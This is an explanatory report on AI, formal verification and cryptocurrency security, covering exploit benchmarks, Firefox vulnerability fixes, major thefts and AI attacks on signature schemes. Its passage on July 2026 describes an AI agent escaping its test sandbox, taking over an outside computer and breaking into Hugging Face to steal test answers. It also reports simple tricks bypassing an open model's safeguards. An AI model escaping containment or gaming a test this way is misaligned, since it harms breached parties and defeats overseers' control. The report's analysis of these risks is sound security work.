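Verified code was protecting large sums before AI could write the proofs. In 2020 the company Runtime Verification proved that the compiled code of Ethereum's deposit contract, through which validators lock up their ether, was correct. It found several serious problems, some caused by the compiler, and the developers fixed them before launch. In 2025 Russell O'Connor and Andrew Poelstra proved that one of the routines in Bitcoin's signature library for computing modular inverses, a step in elliptic-curve calculations, is correct.

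Among the newer projects, OpenVM is the clearest example of verified code in software meant for real use. As of May 2026, Axiom's *Security* page recommended version 1.6.0 for production. Applications can use OpenVM with Ethereum, but Ethereum itself does not require it. The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project aims for bug-free zkVMs by 2027, according to zkSecurity. Success by then would come before Shapira's deadline of September 2028, but it would not fix wallets or old contracts.

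The largest advance since August came from outside blockchains. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of unmodified machine code from the messaging app Signal. The proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, show that AI can verify important parts of existing software. This weakens the objection that only small, specially written programs can be verified. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine rules that people have to trust.

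The proof checker has also improved since the kernel flaws of July. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Compiler faults could still undermine it, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language, and users can check their proofs with both.

### What Alice still has to trust

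Alice's payment depends on much more than the parts these teams verified.

| What Alice relies on | Verified example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Solvency of an 86-byte contract | Other rules, and much larger contracts |
| Ethereum client | Individual instructions in evm-asm | Checking whole blocks, and communication with other computers |
| zkVM | OpenVM's 45 basic instructions | Libraries and the underlying proof system |
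| Wallet and browser | Parts of Signal's code, as a comparison | Displaying the right payment and protecting the key |
| Operating system | seL4, a small kernel | The much larger systems on most phones and laptops |
| Chip | The design of Ibex, a small processor | Larger processors and manufacturing faults |

Linux has roughly 40 million lines of code, more than 4,000 times as many as the verified seL4 kernel, though most of them are for particular devices. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* reports a proof that a small chip design follows the RISC-V rules, with some exceptions, but a phone's main processor is far more complicated.

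Line counts exaggerate the problem, though, because Buterin's secure core would let Alice keep her key away from most of this code. A simple signing device with a verified kernel and its own screen might protect her even if her laptop were full of bugs. But somebody has to build that device, verify how its parts work together and persuade her to use it. Until then, malware on her laptop could read her key even if an Ethereum instruction had been proved correct.

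We also can't infer from these projects how often verification succeeds. If twenty teams tried to verify a program and only the five that succeeded published their work, readers would see only successes, when the true rate was one in four. Teams also tend to verify parts with clear specifications, such as arithmetic instructions and hash functions, so the time and effort these took may be a poor guide to the work needed to verify a wallet's interface or an unusual financial contract.

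It is also hard to measure how many attacks the proofs prevented. Nethermind found no circuit bugs in OpenVM's 45 instructions, so the proofs gave users justified confidence but removed no known flaw. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to compare similar verified and unverified programs that held similar amounts of money over the same period. They would also have to check what each project had proved. Such a check reduced SP1's count of proved instructions from 62 to 51, and was possible only because Succinct had published its proofs.

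## AI hacking in tests and in real attacks

Developers have verified only a small part of the software that holds cryptocurrency, and attackers can already use AI on the rest. Buterin called this transition the primary problem. Researchers have measured how well AI breaks and repairs code, most closely for smart contracts. They can copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day, let an AI attack the copy, and count how much it steals without harming anyone.

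### Stealing from copies of real contracts

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had stolen from between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and react to the results) gets the source code, a million units of the blockchain's currency and 60 minutes. It succeeds if it finishes with a gain of at least 0.1 units. Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together broke 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550 million in simulation.

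The models may have read about many of these thefts in training. A fairer test uses only contracts that attackers robbed after a model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 broke 13 of 20 such contracts, worth $3.7 million. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test on 12 contracts robbed in 2026 and included Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Mythos Preview broke all 12 and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million.

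The amount of money a model takes is an unreliable measure of its skill. In the earlier test, two contracts supplied 92% of the total. Cheng and colleagues report that the amount taken by Anthropic's recent models has doubled every 0.7 months, but a model can double its total by learning to break one more large contract.

Because every contract in the benchmark was breakable, the scores also don't measure how often an attacker searching deployed contracts would find one to exploit. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two it could exploit, for $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

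The same search costs a defender much less. An attacker pays about $1,738 per flaw, because nearly every contract yields nothing. A developer checking one contract pays for one run, which cost $1.22 on average. Eight runs would cost less than $10, though a clean result shows only that this model found no flaw this time.

Falling costs help attackers too. The number of tokens that Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, to about $1,040, the profit would rise to about $2,650.

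### Finding, exploiting and repairing

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that also covers defence. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, from 117 serious flaws that human auditors had reported. Agents have to find the flaws, exploit them, or repair them without breaking the contract. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI suggests that they do better at exploitation because the goal is clear and they keep trying until the money is gone. When looking for flaws, they sometimes stop after the first one.

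OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, checked part of the benchmark and found that four of its "high-severity" flaws could not be exploited. One supposedly let a trader cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails. An agent that correctly judged this code safe would have lost marks. OpenZeppelin also warns that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training.

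*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided that problem by using 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model it tested. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents tried to exploit all 22, with six hours for each, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

This is hard to square with SCONE-bench. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, but Opus 4.5 had already broken 13 of 20 contracts, and Peng and colleagues tested its successor, Opus 4.6. The number of attempts matters, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a chance of

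1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

of succeeding at least once in eight. But the same 10% should have produced about 11 successes in 110 attempts, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The likelier reason is that the agents got different amounts of help. SCONE-bench gives them starting funds and details of the contract's balances and of the exchanges where its tokens trade. Peng and colleagues made their agents work these things out and obtain the tokens they needed. A skilled criminal would give an agent this kind of help, so SCONE-bench is probably the better guide to what such a person can do with AI. Peng and colleagues' result suggests that, in early 2026, someone without those skills couldn't simply ask a model to rob a contract.

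*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on identifying, exploiting and repairing the flaws behind 541 past thefts, using copies of real blockchains. The best agent identified 37.5% of the flaws, took an average of 43.7% of the money the real thieves took, and repaired 23.4% of the contracts. A repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and still allowed legitimate past transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks but passed only 1.1% of the cases, because almost all of its repairs also blocked ordinary users.

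| Test of exploitation | Help the agent gets | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 20 thefts from 2025 | Source code, funds, eight attempts | 65% of contracts |
| SCONE-bench, 12 thefts from 2026 | The same | 100% of contracts |
| EVMbench, flaws from audits | A clean test blockchain | Score of 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 thefts from 2026 | A copy of the blockchain, no hints | None |
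| CyberChainBench, 200 past thefts | Type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the money |

CyberChainBench gave half marks to an agent that stole half the money, but no marks for a repair that almost worked. It also used different sets of contracts for the two tasks. Its scores therefore don't show that AI is twice as good at attacking contracts as at repairing them.

AI agents may even be better at patching ordinary software than at exploiting it. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading agents were notably better at patching, and a system that repaired over 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities. Peng and colleagues point to a similar result in EVMbench, where GPT-5.2 repaired about 90% of the flaws once it was told which mechanism was broken. So when an agent struggles to repair a contract, the difficulty may mostly be in finding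 the flaw.

Developers have written "skills", reusable packages of auditing instructions, to help agents search for flaws. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 83 of them and found that they cover a wide but uneven range of flaws. If many developers rely on the same popular skills, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and an attacker can look for those first.

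### What happened when Mozilla used AI on Firefox

The best evidence that defenders can benefit comes from the browser Firefox. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it within two weeks, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and announced in April, in *The zero-days are numbered*, that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had found.

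Finding 271 flaws is alarming in a browser that experts had been attacking and testing for decades, but an attacker usually needs to combine several to take over a computer, because Firefox runs websites in sandboxes. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 were high-severity, meaning that normal browsing could trigger them, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla generally didn't check whether each flaw would work in a real attack.

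The sandboxes held up fairly well. Mythos Preview found some ways out, but Mozilla's logs also show that it repeatedly tried a route engineers had already closed. After researchers reported several escapes of that type, Mozilla had changed the design to block them all instead of fixing them one at a time. This is good news for Buterin's secure core, which also relies on containing undiscovered flaws.

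More than 100 people contributed code as Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The 271 flaws would have taken almost 11 months to fix at 25 a month, but took the equivalent of less than three weeks at April's rate. A small team that maintains a wallet could run the same model and get a similar list of flaws, but it couldn't fix them that quickly.

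Even if the number of defects is finite, as Mozilla argues, we can't tell from the 271 fixes how many remain. Comparing two independent searches would give a better estimate. If one found 100 flaws, the other found 80, and 40 were on both lists, the second search would have found 40% of the first search's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there would be about 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total. Two similar AI models would probably find too many of the same flaws, making the estimate too low.

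Mozilla admits that it has not found all the flaws, and that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand. In that case, new flaws might appear as fast as AI finds the old ones.

### How long the head start lasts

Mozilla could use Mythos Preview before most attackers had anything like it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restricted the model to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Such a head start ends when a similar model is released with open weights, which anyone can download. Its developer can't take it back or stop users from removing its safeguards.

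GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the strongest such model for hacking in several comparisons. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because it considered the model dangerous, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a closed competitor, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers have also found the model dangerous.

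Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reported that the open model GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that slightly older open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The firm Lyptus Research estimated a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

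Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in hacking ability. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in ordinary software, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built a working attack through the intended flaw in 157 cases. Opus 4.6, released two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, did so in 15. Barry's estimate of a six or seven month lag puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from early 2026, and so nearer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview. But the gap depends on the task. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat newer closed models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at turning vulnerabilities into attacks.

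Defenders also have less time than the full gap between models. Suppose the gap is six and a half months, and a wallet company needs two months to get access to the closed model, three to fix what it finds and one to get customers to update. The company would finish two weeks before attackers catch up, but a one-month delay in getting access would make it two weeks late.

Some crypto companies did not have access to Mythos as early as Mozilla did. When Mozilla announced its 271 fixes, the exchange Coinbase was reportedly still trying to get access, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Identifies 271 Vulnerabilities in Mozilla’s Firefox*. An anonymous developer with one small contract had little chance of being invited to use the model. Meanwhile, attackers don't need to wait for an open model if they can get around a closed model's safeguards.

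### From a patch to an attack

Turning a published fix into an attack used to take an expert. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it turned eight of them into working attacks without help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Each of these gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

Open models can also build exploits. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends the update to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim only had to load a web page.

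Most blockchain clients are also open source, so their developers face the same problem. When Bitcoin's developers repaired the coin-creation bug in 2018, they relied on attackers taking at least a few days to understand the published fix. The Firefox results suggest that developers could not safely rely on that delay today.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, discussed the rush of patches in a post dated 14 September 2026, in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026). Microsoft was about to fix a record 972 or so vulnerabilities in one month, after about 620 in August and 570 in July. Schneier thinks AI was helping defenders more than attackers here. He expects the counts to keep rising as AI gets better at finding flaws, then fall as it runs out of them, though he doesn't claim to know how high they will go or how quickly they will fall. In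 the meantime, he agrees with Microsoft that people now need to install patches "immediately".

Schneier's prediction depends on how many flaws new code adds. Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 20 a month, and AI finds a tenth of the existing flaws each month. AI finds 100 in the first month, and the monthly count then falls towards the 20 new flaws added each month. But if careless AI-written code adds 150 flaws a month, the count climbs from 100 towards 150 and stays there, so the rise Schneier predicts would happen but the fall would not.

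### Contracts that nobody can patch

A browser that updates itself can be fixed "immediately", but only 153 (28%) of the 541 robbed contracts in CyberChainBench had a design that allowed upgrades. For the rest, developers can only ask users to leave or try to move the money before an attacker does. This proved unreliable for the two flawed contracts that Xiao and colleagues' agents found among the 2,849. The developers of one did not answer, and an anonymous rescuer eventually took the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developers of the other, and four days after the agents discovered its flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

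Old contracts with more money in them have the same weakness. In January 2026, an attacker took about $26 million from Truebit, a computing project, by exploiting an arithmetic error in a contract about five years old. The Truebit theft is one of 12 in the newer SCONE-bench test, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 managed to repeat it. Every improvement in AI gives attackers another chance at code written before such models existed.

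Some upgradeable contracts require the administrator to announce a change a day or two in advance, so that users who distrust the change can withdraw their money. This protects users from a dishonest administrator, but if the change repairs a flaw, it also gives attackers that time to study the new code. An emergency stop that works without a delay would help, provided that whoever controls it is available and honest.

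Changing a blockchain's rules, such as by adding a new signature scheme to Bitcoin, takes even longer, so starting after an attack appears would be far too late.

### Where thieves got the money

The largest thefts of early 2026 did not exploit mistakes in contract code. On 1 April, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana. They had spent months posing as a trading firm and gaining the trust of people who worked on the project, and they got holders of administrative keys to approve transactions that later gave the thieves control. In March, someone used a signing key obtained from Resolv, the issuer of a dollar token, to create unbacked tokens and took about $25 million.

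The clearest supply-chain theft happened a year earlier, in February 2025, when North Korean hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose wallet software the exchange Bybit used. They changed the website where Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff saw what looked like a routine payment and signed a transaction that gave the hackers about $1.5 billion.

| Cause | Example | Loss | Would a proof about the contract have helped? |
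|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaw | Truebit, January 2026 | $26 million | Yes, with a correct rule about prices |
| Stolen key | Resolv, March 2026 | $25 million | Only if it enforced a limit on new tokens |
| Deception of staff | Drift, April 2026 | $285 million | Only if it limited what administrators could do |
| Compromised servers | Kelp DAO, April 2026 | $292 million | Only with a rule about who confirms transfers |
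| Supply chain | Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | No, because the signers' screens were false |

These are examples, so we can't infer from them how common each cause is. But the 541 thefts through contract flaws in CyberChainBench, from 2020 to 2026, total about $1.1 billion, less than the Bybit theft alone. Half of them brought in less than about $49,000. Exceptions include the rounding error that cost users of the exchange Balancer over $120 million in November 2025.

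October's $6.3 billion hack of Binance was about ten times as large as the four 2026 thefts in the table combined. Any percentage breakdown for the whole of 2026 would therefore depend mostly on that hack, and whichever category it belonged to would appear to be the main danger.

### Would verified code have saved Kelp DAO?

Kelp DAO takes deposits of ether, earns rewards on them by helping to validate Ethereum, and gives depositors a token called rsETH. People can move rsETH to other blockchains over a bridge, which holds the original tokens on Ethereum while copies circulate elsewhere. When someone destroys copies on another blockchain, the bridge releases the same number of originals.

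The contract on Ethereum can't read the other blockchain, so it needs an outside message confirming that the copies are gone. Kelp used a messaging system from the company LayerZero that lets each project choose how many independent verifiers must confirm a message, and Kelp's bridge required only one.

On 18 April 2026, attackers made that verifier confirm something that had not happened. LayerZero said they took over some of the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data and flooded the others with traffic, so that the verifier relied on the compromised ones. The contract received a properly confirmed message and released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The thieves then used much of it as collateral to borrow ether from lending platforms, whose contracts also worked as designed. LayerZero blamed North Korean hackers for the attack and Kelp for relying on one verifier.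 Kelp replied that it had followed LayerZero's default settings.

The obvious rule to prove is that the contract releases tokens only after receiving a valid confirmation. That proof would not have stopped the theft, because the contract followed the rule throughout. Users wanted the bridge to release tokens only after someone had destroyed the same number of copies. To prove that it would, a developer would have to assume that the verifier's confirmations are always correct. That assumption was false on 18 April, so the theorem, though still true, would not have protected the tokens.

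Still, writing down the assumption might have made someone notice that $292 million depended on one verifier. A developer could also have tried to prove a different theorem, that no single party can cause a release, and the proof would have failed with Kelp's settings. But a second verifier would have helped little if it read from the same servers.

A limit on withdrawals would have been easier to prove. If the bridge could release at most $10 million an hour, and Kelp took an hour to notice the theft and stop the contract, the thieves would have stolen roughly $10 million.

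The most ambitious solution would replace the verifier with a short mathematical proof that the other blockchain had recorded the destruction of the copies. The contract would check this proof itself, so false data from a server would not pass. The bridge would then depend on the kind of software in which zkSecurity found a missing check, so verifying that software would be very important. Buterin's wider programme could therefore have prevented the Kelp theft, but a proof about the existing contract probably wouldn't have.

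### Where attackers are known to have used AI

None of this required AI. LayerZero's explanation of the Kelp theft describes methods that skilled people have used for years, though the attackers may have used a model. The thief who exploited the second flaw that Xiao and colleagues had found may also have used one. But a person could have noticed that flaw, and the four-day coincidence doesn't establish that a similar agent found it.

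The evidence from outside crypto is firmer. The October 2025 Schneier on Security essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* lists several cases from that summer. Anthropic caught a criminal who was using Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand. Ukrainian officials found Russian malware that queried a language model for instructions while it ran.

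A more advanced attack happened by accident in July 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent used a previously unknown flaw to escape, took over an outside computer as a base, and then got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over less than five days. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to steal the answers to the test.

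The agent wasn't after money, but it broke into servers that a target relied on, as the Kelp thieves needed to do. AI could therefore make thefts like Kelp's easier even if every smart contract were perfect.

Criminals are certainly interested in using AI for hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help with hacking. The posts are evidence of intent, and some of the users have probably gone further, but the posts don't connect AI to any particular theft. The large increase in crypto security incidents reported by Blockaid doesn't either, although we would expect one if AI were helping.

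### Comparing the tests with the thefts

In both the tests and the real thefts, a few targets held most of the money, and a flaw in a neglected contract could go undiscovered for years.

The big thieves of early 2026 tricked people and attacked servers, which seems at odds with tests in which a model could break 12 contracts out of 12, a result that would suggest many large code thefts. One possible explanation is that the contracts holding the most money are harder to break than those in the benchmarks. OpenAI makes this point about EVMbench, since heavily used contracts get far more scrutiny than an average audit provides. Timing may also explain the difference, because Mythos Preview was still restricted when thieves robbed Drift and Kelp, and GLM-5.3 came out only in August. If timing is the reason, code thefts should grow in late 2026 and 2027, but if scrutiny is the reason, the growth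 should be mostly in small thefts from obscure contracts.

The benchmarks also leave out the attack methods that cost victims the most. Xiao and colleagues deliberately excluded stealing keys and deceiving staff from SCONE-bench. The survey of security agents found little research on how AI moves through a network after breaking in, and none on how it stays there unnoticed. So the tests may overstate the danger to well-audited contracts and barely measure the danger to the people and servers around them.

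Records of thefts have the opposite gap, because they contain only the attacks that worked. Nobody can count the thefts Mozilla prevented by repairing Firefox, or the contracts a developer fixed after a $1.22 scan. A transaction that empties a contract also looks the same on the blockchain whether a person or an AI wrote it. Investigators need the attacker's own logs to tell the difference. Hugging Face had such logs, but thieves rarely leave them behind.

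## Whether AI can weaken the cryptography itself

If a stranger can calculate a private key, neither good wallet code nor a careful owner can protect the coins. In his September reply, as quoted, Buterin called a break in hash functions or proof of work very unlikely but gave no estimate for the elliptic-curve signatures that protect wallets. Six weeks earlier, an AI model had found a serious weakness in a newer signature scheme. By December, the US government was warning about cryptography already in use.

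### Weakened or broken

The best published attack on a Bitcoin key takes about 2^128 operations, or 3.4 × 10^38. If a new method halved the security from 128 bits to 64, the attack would take 2^64 operations, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Halving the bits would therefore divide the work by about 18 billion billion, not by two.

A graphics card that does a billion of these operations per second would need 585 years to do 2^64 of them, while 30,000 cards would need a week. Justin Drake's October scenario, in which a large cluster of graphics chips recovers a key in about a week, therefore amounts to losing roughly half of Bitcoin's 128 bits of security. If each card rents for $1 an hour, recovering one key would cost about $5 million. That is more than a typical early mining reward is worth (50 bitcoins at $48,000 each, or $2.4 million), but a small fraction of an exchange's reserves.

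Larger parameters can restore the margin. On a 512-bit curve, the same method would again take 2^128 operations. Signatures would double to about 140 bytes, and signing would take roughly eight times as long, because there would be twice as many steps and each multiplication would take about four times the work. Larger parameters don't help if the attack is fast enough, as the hypothetical method in the last row shows.

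| Attack on a curve with k-bit numbers | Work at 256 bits | Work at 512 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best published method, 2^(k/2) | 2^128 | 2^256 |
| A method that weakens the curve, 2^(k/4) | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| A method that breaks the curve, k^6 | 2^48 | 2^54 |

If an attacker used the last method, doubling the key length would multiply the work by only 64, so cryptographers would have to abandon the curve.

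A messaging app can switch to longer keys with a software update. Bitcoin would need much the same migration whether its curve was weakened or broken, but if the curve was only weakened, a slow, expensive attack would leave most owners time to complete the migration.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, and its designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

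It is unclear what "halves" means here. HAWK's smaller standard version aimed at 128 bits of security, so halving that would leave 64 bits and divide the attacker's work by 2^64. But Boorghani's *ripple is preparing xrp ledger for quantum computers before q day arrives* says that an Anthropic model cut the work of breaking a leading candidate, evidently HAWK, by a factor of 67 million, or about 2^26. That would leave 102 bits, a loss of only about a fifth.

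The two figures may describe different versions of HAWK. Its designers also published a deliberately small version, aimed at 64 bits of security, for researchers to practise on. A 26-bit reduction would leave 38 bits, not far above half, and an ordinary computer can perform 2^38 operations. If the attack roughly halves the exponent, the reduction would be much larger for the full-sized versions. This explanation is an inference, though it fits the numbers.

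The designers could have restored the security margin by switching to HAWK's larger version, but that would have increased the signature from 555 bytes to 1,221. Small signatures were one of HAWK's main attractions, so an attack far too slow to forge anything could still remove a main reason for choosing it.

Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses HAWK, so the attack put no coins at risk, but it is evidence of what AI can find and how cheaply. The $100,000 paid for discovering the method, and running it is a separate cost. More than 1.7 million bitcoins sit in early outputs with visible public keys, so a thief could justify paying for thousands of such searches for a weakness in Bitcoin's curve, even if each had a very small chance of success.

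Still, HAWK was a much easier target than Bitcoin's curve. People regularly break new schemes without AI. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, another candidate, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Cryptographers have been attacking elliptic-curve cryptography since it was proposed in 1985.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI's new skill has arrived at a good time, because the world is choosing replacements for its older cryptography anyway. Schemes that survive AI attacks will deserve more confidence. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world where hash functions are secure but public-key encryption is impossible. Minicrypt would be terrible for private messaging between strangers but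 less harmful to cryptocurrencies, because a payment needs signatures, which can be built from hash functions alone.

Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) draws a different lesson, that organisations must be able to replace an algorithm quickly. Entrust sells security products and could profit from this advice, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the National Security Agency wants the same ability in US national security systems. The advice is hard to apply to Bitcoin because replacing an algorithm there requires social consensus.

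### Reduced AES and the RSA records

Claude also found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, a widely used cipher, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Some wallets use AES to encrypt stored keys, but blockchains don't use it to authorise payments.

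The AES work is still the most relevant of these results to Buterin's estimate about hashes, because SHA-256 also repeats a simple scrambling step, 64 times. By 2024, researchers could produce two inputs with the same fingerprint for a 31-step version. AI might raise that number. A method that reached 35 steps would be impressive but would not affect Bitcoin's miners or addresses.

In September, PostQuantum.com reported that someone had used Claude to factor RSA-896, 16 days after RSA-260 was factored. RSA-896 is 896 bits long and RSA-260 is 862. Both come from an old public challenge, and each is the product of two secret primes. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding such primes.

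Factoring numbers of these sizes doesn't require a new mathematical idea. In 2020, a team factored an 829-bit challenge number using the equivalent of about 2,700 processor cores running for a year. By the usual formula for their method, the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work. Claude could have helped by improving the software. A mathematical breakthrough would greatly reduce the computing needed, but the record alone can't establish that this happened. Websites commonly use 2,048-bit RSA keys, which by the same formula take about 35 billion times as much work to break as RSA-896.

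Bitcoin and Ethereum don't sign payments with RSA, and the sieve doesn't work on Bitcoin's curve. The sieve collects numbers that split entirely into small primes and combines them to find the secret. Points on Bitcoin's curve have no known equivalent of small primes, so a 256-bit curve can be as secure as RSA with keys of about 3,000 bits. RSA does protect some of the websites and updates that deliver wallet software, so a real break of RSA could still expose crypto users to malware.

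### Why the Riemann proof recovers no keys

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released with Claude in November, caused more public alarm about Bitcoin than HAWK had. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. It implies a tight limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. For 2^256, roughly the first 35 of the estimate's 75 digits are now certain to be correct.

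This count doesn't help anyone steal Alice's coins. The primes in Bitcoin's curve are fixed and public, and knowing how many others exist doesn't narrow the search for her private key.

More generally, mathematicians had long been free to assume the hypothesis and build algorithms on it. If an algorithm recovered private keys because the hypothesis is true, it would have worked before anyone proved it. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, for example, relied on a generalised form of the hypothesis that Alpöge's proof also covers. The proof guarantees that the test always answers correctly, but the test runs no faster than before.

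Helmut Hasse proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for elliptic curves in 1933. Under his theorem, the number of points on a curve modulo a prime p differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. Cryptographers already knew the theorem when they began using these curves half a century later, and it has not helped anyone find keys.

K33, a crypto research and brokerage firm, reached the same conclusion in its November report, according to InternetUA's *Ethereum готується до загрози від штучного інтелекту, а біткоїн поки в безпеці* (2026). K33 also discussed P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also fairly easy to solve. Checking a guessed private key is easy, so a proof that P equals NP would mean that some method can find keys in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the key's length. But that power could be large. If it were 20, finding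 a 256-bit key would take 256^20, or 2^160, steps, far more than today's attacks need. K33 noted that proving P differs from NP wouldn't guarantee Bitcoin's safety, because faster attacks could still exist.

K33 was right about the theorem, but its argument doesn't fully support its claim that Bitcoin was as well protected as it was at launch. An AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may also be good at finding attacks, even though the proof itself contains none. The US government's warning came within a week of InternetUA's article.

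### Bunker mode

In October, Drake had called for a "bunker mode" in which people move their funds to new addresses with hidden public keys. iProUP reported on 10 October that Buterin backed him, while the technology chief of hardware wallet maker Ledger replied that alarm was premature.

According to Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, Buterin urged developers in a post on X on 8 October to prepare for AI attacks on both conventional and post-quantum cryptography, but cautioned owners against rushing to move their money. He wanted people to reduce their exposure without unnecessary transfers.

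Moving coins is also risky, because an owner may lose the new recovery phrase, copy the wrong address or download a fake wallet from a scammer exploiting the panic. If one owner in 500 loses everything this way, moving makes sense only when the chance of losing the coins to an early attack is above 0.2%. An exchange with experienced staff can move coins far more safely, and its reserves would be among the first targets. Drake's advice could therefore be right for an exchange but not for a beginner with $300.

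A rush would also be slow, because Bitcoin records roughly half a million transactions a day. If 50 million addresses each needed one, they would fill the network for more than three months. On Ethereum, the method suits savings much better than an account in daily use, which soon reveals its key again.

In the October post, Buterin worried mainly about lattices, which underlie the post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA and also fully homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it. Lattice problems have been studied less than factoring, and AI might find weaknesses that people had missed. According to Ishtiaque's report, he also warned that elliptic curves could fail sooner than expected. These warnings at least partly fill the gap in the September reply.

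On 19 October, Buterin supported Ethereum's plan to build on hash functions while leaving open a later use of lattices, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*. Anthropic's theoretical lattice attack of 30 November supports his worry about where new attacks would appear. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, so it doesn't show that lattice signatures are unsafe.

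### The secret weaknesses

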